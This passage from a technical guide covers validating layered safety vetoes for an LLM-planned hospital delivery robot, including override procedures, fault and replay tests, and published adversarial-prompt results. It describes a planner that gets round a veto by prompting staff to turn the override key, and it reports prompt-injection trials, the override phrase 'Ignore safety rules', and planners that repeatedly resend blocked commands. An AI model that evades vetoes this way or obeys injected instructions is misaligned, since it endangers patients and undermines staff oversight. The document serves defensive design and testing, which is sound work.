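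- **Overrides.** No software interface can switch an override on. It takes a physical key, and the planner has no access to the robot's maintenance accounts.
- **Other machines.** The planner cannot ask a second robot, a lift or an automatic door to do what its own robot may not, unless that request passes the same checks.

A planner that can send messages to staff could also get around a veto by prompting them to override it. It might truthfully write that the delivery is late and that turning the override key would fix this, and a busy nurse may well do it. The planner should be able to report a refusal in fixed wording, such as "package code does not match the order". It should leave the remedy to the staff, and only people should request an override.

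### An override procedure for the delivery robot

The hospital first decides which functions staff may override, because a nurse waiting for a late delivery is in a poor position to judge that.

| Function | Override allowed? | Compensating measure | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package check | Yes, except for controlled drugs | A pharmacist and the receiving nurse each scan the package with a separate scanner | 8 hours |
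| Doorway tags that confirm the position | Yes | Staff lock the private offices along the route | 24 hours |
| Protective stop | Only in a closed area without patients | An attendant with a stop button, at 0.3 m/s or less | 1 hour |
| Emergency stop button | No | None | None |

The times are examples, and each hospital would have to derive its own from its risk targets. Suppose now that the scanner for the package check fails at 09:00 and the spare part will arrive at 14:00:

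1. **Request.** The ward's shift leader names the robot, the function, the fault and the expected repair time. "Robot not working" is not an acceptable reason.
2. **Check for other overrides.** If another override is active on the same robot, the request fails, because nobody has analysed the combination.
3. **Put the compensating measure in place.** The pharmacist and the nurse receive working scanners and try them on a wrong package before the override starts.
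4. **Approve.** The duty pharmacist and a robot technician both sign. Neither of them may be the person who made the request.
5. **Switch on.** The technician turns a key on the robot and sets the timer to 15:00, which leaves an hour for the repair. An amber light on the robot and a notice on the ward's screen stay on until the override ends.
6. **Hand over.** At each change of shift, the outgoing leader shows the incoming one the list of active overrides, and both sign it.
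7. **Repair and test.** The technician fits the part and presents one correct and one wrong package. The check must accept the first and refuse the second.
8. **Close.** The technician removes the key, and a second person confirms that the light is off and enters the time in the log.

The override should replace one test inside one layer. If $S$ is 1 when the robot's scanner confirms the package, $V$ is 1 while the override is valid, and $K$ covers all the other tests in the capability check, the check becomes:

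$$C = K \wedge (S \vee V)$$

The destination, expiry time and operator's signature are still checked, and the other two layers must still permit the action. $V$ returns to 0 automatically when the timer runs out, the timer fails or the robot restarts. The robot may then finish a delivery it has already loaded, because the package check applies at loading, but it will not accept another package.

If the part does not arrive by 15:00, the shift leader has to make a new request, and the override may not exceed eight hours in total. After that, porters carry the packages. If extensions were easy to get, the limit would have little effect. An override that staff renew every morning is a permanent change made without the analysis that permanent changes require.

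Somebody should count the overrides each month by function and cause. Three for the same scanner suggest a fault in its design or mounting. A month with no overrides should also be checked, because it may mean either that the equipment is reliable or that people have found a quicker way that isn't logged. Comparing wheel distance with authorised journeys can help to distinguish the two, at least for movement. For the package check, a technician can present a wrong package without warning and see whether the robot takes it.

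## Testing the finished system and judging whether it is ready

Before the delivery robot enters service, the hospital needs a fuller set of tests than presenting a wrong package without warning, which tests only one check on one day. The tests should run in a closed area with a padded dummy in place of a patient. Beforehand, the test team records the expected result of each test and the versions of all hardware, software, maps and rules.

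The team also needs a record of the robot's actions that is independent of the layers' logs, because a layer that fails to detect a forbidden action will not log it as forbidden. This record could include video and readings from a meter on the motor supply.

Every test in which the robot should stay still needs a matching test in which it should move, because a robot that cannot move at all, such as one with a flat battery, would pass the first test.

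### Each layer alone

The first tests show that each layer can prevent an action when the other two permit it.

| Layer under test | Why the other two permit | What should stop the robot | Matching run in which it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform authorisation | The order is valid and the corridor is clear | A technician takes control | The technician hands control back |
| Capability check | The login is valid and the corridor is clear | The planner proposes Station 103 | The planner proposes Station 101 |
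| Local safety controller | The login and the order are valid | The dummy rolls out 1.4 m ahead | The dummy stays behind the curtain |

The team then repeats the runs with the other two layers switched off and a fixed "permit" signal in their place, to reveal hidden dependence between layers. For example, a capability check that gets the robot's position from a program inside the platform software may work only while that software is running.

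The equipment that supplies the fixed signal is a bypass, so staff must remove it before the robot enters service. A plug-in test connector is better than a special software version because it lets the team test the same software that will go into service.

For each layer, the team needs a test run for every row of the hazard table in which the designer counts that layer as protection.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* reports a related experiment that removed one component at a time. The full framework intercepted 97.2% of unauthorised actions. This fell to 50.9% without the admission check, 56.7% without the policy guard and 79.3% without human approval. All three components contribute, but the experiment doesn't show how many unauthorised actions each would stop alone, which a designer needs to know before counting any of them as a separate layer.

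### Loss of power, network, clock and sensor data

| What the team removes | How | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Switch off each computer in turn, then all of them; also lower the voltage slowly | The brakes engage, and the robot stays still when power returns |
| Network | Disconnect it, then reconnect it with a one-second delay | The robot stops, and late permissions have no effect |
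| Clock | Stop it, then set it back an hour | An expired order stays expired |
| Sensor data | Unplug the scanner, cover its window, repeat an old scan, send an impossible distance | The local safety controller treats each one as a fault and brakes |

A complete loss of data is usually the easiest fault to detect. Delayed messages and repeated scans are harder to spot because the data still looks normal. The team should test each fault with the robot parked, at full speed and in the middle of a handover.

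IEC 61511-1 requires similar tests of plant equipment. Validation must cover invalid sensor values, loss of power, the system's state once power returns, resets, bypasses, start-up overrides and manual shutdown.

### Old approvals and other routes to the motors

Next, the team sends the robot an order that was once genuine:

- after the robot has completed the delivery;
- after the operator has cancelled it;
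- to a second robot;
- after a power cut immediately following the handover;
- after restoring the robot's computer from yesterday's backup.

The last two are the most likely to succeed, because the robot may have lost its record of used orders. Chepuri and Srivastava included a replay test among their hand-built attacks, but one case can't cover all these situations.

To look for command paths that bypass a layer, the team lists every program, account and port that might reach the motor controller, including the joystick, the debugging port and the update service. It then raises the wheels off the floor and sends a slow wheel command from each. Only commands that have passed all the layers should turn the wheels. The team should also test during the first few seconds after start-up.

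The team also has to send forbidden requests through the interfaces the planner is allowed to use. *ROSClaw* enforces its speed limits on direct velocity commands. When the planner sets a navigation goal instead, ROSClaw checks that the planner may use the navigation interface and leaves the speed to the robot's own software. Testing only velocity commands would miss the navigation interface, which a delivery robot uses most.

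### False refusals and time to stop

The team measures false refusals by running ordinary deliveries. An earlier example allowed each layer one false refusal in about 1,170 good actions, so that false refusals would interrupt only 5% of tasks. To show that a layer meets this limit, the team needs about 3,500 good actions with no false refusal from that layer. At 20 actions per delivery, this is 175 deliveries, or three and a half days of normal work.

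For forbidden actions, the time of the refusal matters as well as the refusal itself. Or proposes measuring the share of invalid actions that a system interrupts before the robot is physically committed:

$$\text{PCIR} = \frac{\text{invalid actions interrupted in time}}{\text{all invalid actions proposed}}$$

The pre-commit intervention rate (PCIR) is the percentage of invalid actions that a layer refuses before they are committed. If a layer refuses 98 of 100 invalid actions but eight of the refusals come too late, its PCIR is 90%. Another recommended measure is how badly the resulting action still violates the limits, since a controller may slow a robot down without slowing it enough.

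The delivery robot should stop from 1.2 m/s within 1.0 s and 0.75 m, before the safety margin is added. The team times each stop from when the dummy appears until the wheels stop, with the robot carrying its heaviest load on the most slippery floor. The longest stop matters more than the average. If 59 stops in a row are within the limit, the team can be 95% confident that at least 95% of stops under those conditions will also be within it.

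Software timings cannot replace this measurement. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* reports that the checks before an action took less than a microsecond in simulation, and estimates that a single ROS 2 service call on a real robot would add 100 to 500 microseconds. Both are small compared with the robot's 0.25 s reaction time, most of which probably comes from the scanner, the network and the brakes.

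### When to repeat the tests

IEC 61511-1 requires periodic tests of the whole chain, from the sensor to the device that stops the hazard, at intervals taken from the failure calculation. Technicians must record the results, including the condition in which they found and left the equipment. If they clean a scanner before testing it, the test will not show whether dirt had disabled it.

A change to the robot calls for the tests that it could affect:

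| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New planner model or prompt | Attacks on the planner, rate of forbidden proposals, false refusals |
| New map or rules | Capability check alone, keep-out zones, false refusals |
| New scanner, brakes or safety software | Local safety controller alone, sensor faults, time to stop |
| Platform update | Platform authorisation alone, old approvals, search for other routes |

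A new planner can greatly change how often the layers have to act, even if the layers stay the same. *ROSClaw* tested four models with the same 100 adversarial prompts on a small wheeled robot, including "Ignore safety rules". At least one proposal needed blocking in 9% of prompts with GPT-5.2, 14% with Claude Opus 4.6, 31% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43% with Llama 4 Maverick. These models are no longer the newest, but the nearly fivefold spread is a good reason to repeat the measurement with every new planner. If a layer misses a fixed share of forbidden proposals, the number of forbidden actions it lets through rises in proportion to the number proposed.

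### Published test results

Designers can get some idea of what to expect from four published systems. The table includes only cases that challenged the checks, and the upper limits assume independent trials.

| Source | Setting | Forbidden cases let through | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) | Good actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chepuri and Srivastava | Software without a robot or simulator | 0 of 109 | 2.7% | 0 of 7 |
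| *Harnessing Embodied Agents* | Simulation | 17 of 507 | 5% | 0 of 493 |
| Obi and colleagues | Written commands | 0 of 100 | 3.0% | 6 of 83 |
| Obi and colleagues | Household simulator | 0 of 30 | 9.5% | None tested |
| *ROSClaw* | Real wheeled robot | None recorded | Not applicable | Not measured |

Chepuri and Srivastava ran ten attack trials for each combination of six attack types, two planners and two ways of writing the attack, 240 in total. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the planted instruction in 18% of trials with fixed wording and 20% when a second model revised the wording after each reply. Qwen2.5 7B followed it in 83% of trials with fixed wording and 60% with revised wording.

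Neither planner followed an instruction to use an ability that the order didn't grant, such as switching on a camera. The live trials therefore don't show how the gate handles such requests, although it blocked one in the hand-built tests. The seven good actions are also too few to estimate the rate of false refusals reliably. Even a gate that refused a third of good actions would accept all seven about 6% of the time.

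*Harnessing Embodied Agents* reports 1,000 simulated trials per method, about half of them with an unauthorised action. Its framework intercepted 96.2% of these actions, averaged over five runs. Imitations of two earlier systems, AutoRT and RoboGuard, did equally well because they used the same rules. However, the imitations did not monitor execution, so every violation that arose during an action continued. The new framework detected 61.3% of these violations and cut the rate of unsafe continuation to 22.2%.

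These monitoring figures are weak evidence about a real robot. The simulated monitor detects a violation with a probability that the experimenters set in advance, so the 61.3% largely reflects their settings. When they varied the setting from zero to its maximum, detection rose from 0% to 96.4%. Unsafe continuation had already fallen to 79.6% with detection at zero, so some of its fall has another cause. The monitor detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, mainly because it checked for people only in the profile for shared spaces. A delivery robot needs a certified scanner to detect people who come too close.

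In Obi and colleagues' benchmark of written commands, SafeGate blocked 6 of the 83 safe commands, 4 of them by asking a question. Gemini 2.5 Flash on its own blocked 73. At SafeGate's rate, a hospital with 50 deliveries a day would have three or four interrupted before the robot set off.

SafeGate blocked all 30 scenarios in a household simulator, but every scenario was hazardous, so a program that refused everything would have scored just as well. The results from a physical robot are only descriptive.

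*ROSClaw* has the most realistic setting. Besides the wheeled robot, it ran 50 adversarial prompts per model on a four-legged robot and another 50 on a humanoid. The paper reports that no action outside the policy reached the robots. But it counts an action as outside the policy only if the validator blocked it, so the count leaves out any action the validator wrongly allowed. The result shows that blocked commands stayed blocked, but it can't give a miss rate. Estimating one requires labelling the proposed actions without using the validator's decisions.

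The logs also contained cases where planners kept sending the same blocked command. These cases accounted for 19% of failed tasks overall and 31% of Llama 4 Maverick's. ROSClaw had no automatic limit on retries, so a test plan should check that the robot has one.

### How much a run without misses proves

Suppose a layer misses a share $p$ of forbidden actions, and the trials are independent. The chance of no misses in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

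$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The layer made no mistakes in 109 trials, but $p_{\max}$ is still 2.7%, which supports a risk reduction factor of only about 37. The table gives the number of trials needed to support higher and lower factors.

| Risk reduction factor claimed | Highest miss rate | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 29 | 46 |
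| 100 | 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

The package check in the earlier example needed a factor of 100. At one wrong package a minute, a technician could complete 299 trials in about five hours. If the check misses a wrong package and the team repairs the check, the count goes back to zero, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

The trials also need to differ from each other and resemble the cases that will occur in use. Presenting one wrong package to a deterministic check 299 times proves little more than presenting it once. Similarly, the 109 actions in Chepuri and Srivastava's trials fall into five categories of 17 to 29 actions each. All 17 changes of destination were refused, but that result alone is consistent with a miss rate of up to 16%.

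Trials can't establish the failure rate of the protective stop. Showing that the rate is below one dangerous failure per million hours would take three million hours without a failure, or about 342 years of continuous running. The team can test whether the stop works and how quickly, but the rate has to come from component data and the design methods in the safety standards.

### Why attackers need a different kind of test

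The formula assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases, but an attacker looks for cases that the tests missed. Suppose a check wrongly permits one in 10,000 proposals. A test with 3,000 random proposals has a 74% chance of finding no mistake, in which case the team would correctly report a miss rate below 0.1% for random proposals. An attacker who can try 1,000 proposals an hour has about a 91% chance of finding a mistake within a day.

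Counting adaptive attacks as trials doesn't solve this, since each attempt depends on the result of the last. In Chepuri and Srivastava's adaptive trials, the attacking model revised its text after receiving the planner's response. The text was meant to mislead the planner, so the trials provide little evidence about an attacker who already controls the planner and is looking for an error in the gate.

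A better test gives a skilled tester direct access to the gate's input, the full rules and the reason for each refusal. The report should state what the tester knew, how many attempts and hours they had, and what they found. "Two people found no way past the gate in ten days" is useful evidence, but it can't be meaningfully converted into a probability. Every successful attack and variations on it become permanent test cases, so that the tests catch the same error if a later update brings it back.

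For a small deterministic check, the team can also test every combination of a few important fields, or prove that the program follows its rules. Neither method will reveal errors in the rules themselves.

### Who should assess the system

The people who built the robot can run most of these tests, but someone else has to judge the results. IEC 61511-1 requires the assessment team to include at least one senior, competent person who was not involved in the design project. The team also needs technical and operating expertise, and access to all the information it requests. At least one assessment must take place before the hazards are present. IEC 61508 requires more independence as the potential consequences become more severe, from a separate person to a separate department and then a separate organisation.

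For the delivery robot, a safety engineer from another department could lead the assessment of the package check. An outside body would be better for the protective stop, because a mistake there could injure someone. The assessor shouldn't report to the manager responsible for the launch date. The assessment must also cover the test tools, since a simulator that never produces a late message will hide any faults in how the system handles one.

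### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive. According to its text as corrected in 2023, it applies from 20 January 2027. An assessor should check the Official Journal for later amendments before relying on that date.

The regulation expressly counts software as a safety component if it performs a safety function, is placed on the market independently, and would endanger people if it failed. A separately sold program that detects pedestrians and stops robots would therefore be a safety component and need its own conformity assessment. If the robot's maker builds the same function into the robot, it is assessed as part of the whole machine. A capability check that only prevents wrong deliveries is less likely to count as a safety component.

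Safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning need an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated. It is debatable whether this wording covers a neural network that stops learning before it is sold, so a manufacturer should settle the question with a notified body early.

A section of the regulation on protection against corruption has four consequences for a layered veto:

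- Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for safety, and protect them against accidental and deliberate corruption.
- The machine must be able to show which safety-relevant software is installed.
- The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in that software or change to its configuration, whether legitimate or not.

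A map is also safety-critical data if it contains a keep-out zone that protects people. To test these requirements, the team can connect an unknown device to every port and change one entry in each critical file. The robot must remain safe and record the change.

The control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazardous situation. Manufacturers have to make it possible to keep a log of interventions and safety-software versions for five years after each upload.

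A hospital that modifies its robot may legally become the manufacturer of the modified robot and take on the duties that come with that role. This can happen if the hospital adds a planner that the original maker did not foresee, and the planner creates a new hazard that requires new protective devices and changes to the safety control system.

### An assessor's checklist

The robot should stay out of service while there is an unresolved question about a hazard that could injure someone. For lesser hazards, the assessor may accept a temporary restriction, such as not letting the robot deliver controlled drugs.

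| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Does every hazard have a layer that can act on it? | The hazard table, with the source of each layer's data |
| Can each layer prevent the action alone? | Test records with the other two layers permitting, and the matching runs in which the robot moved |
| Does the robot stay safe without power, network, correct time or valid sensor data? | Results for complete loss, degraded data and recovery |
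| Do old approvals fail? | Replays after completion, cancellation, a power cut and a restored backup |
| Can a command avoid a layer? | The list of programs and ports, with a result for each |
| Does the robot stop in time? | The longest measured stop, with the load, floor and speed |
| Can staff work with the false refusals? | Counts from ordinary deliveries, and the time staff spent on each interruption |
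| Do the test counts support the claimed risk reduction? | The number of distinct trials, all misses, and any repairs that restarted the count |
| Has somebody attacked the layers directly? | The tester's knowledge, time, attempts and findings |
| Does the robot match the system that the team tested? | Version numbers and checksums, read from the robot itself |
| Are all test bypasses and forced values gone? | An inspection after the last test, signed by a second person |
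| Do staff know how to stop, reset and report a fault? | Training records and a practical demonstration on the ward |
| Who repeats the tests after a change? | A named person, a schedule and the authority to take the robot out of service |
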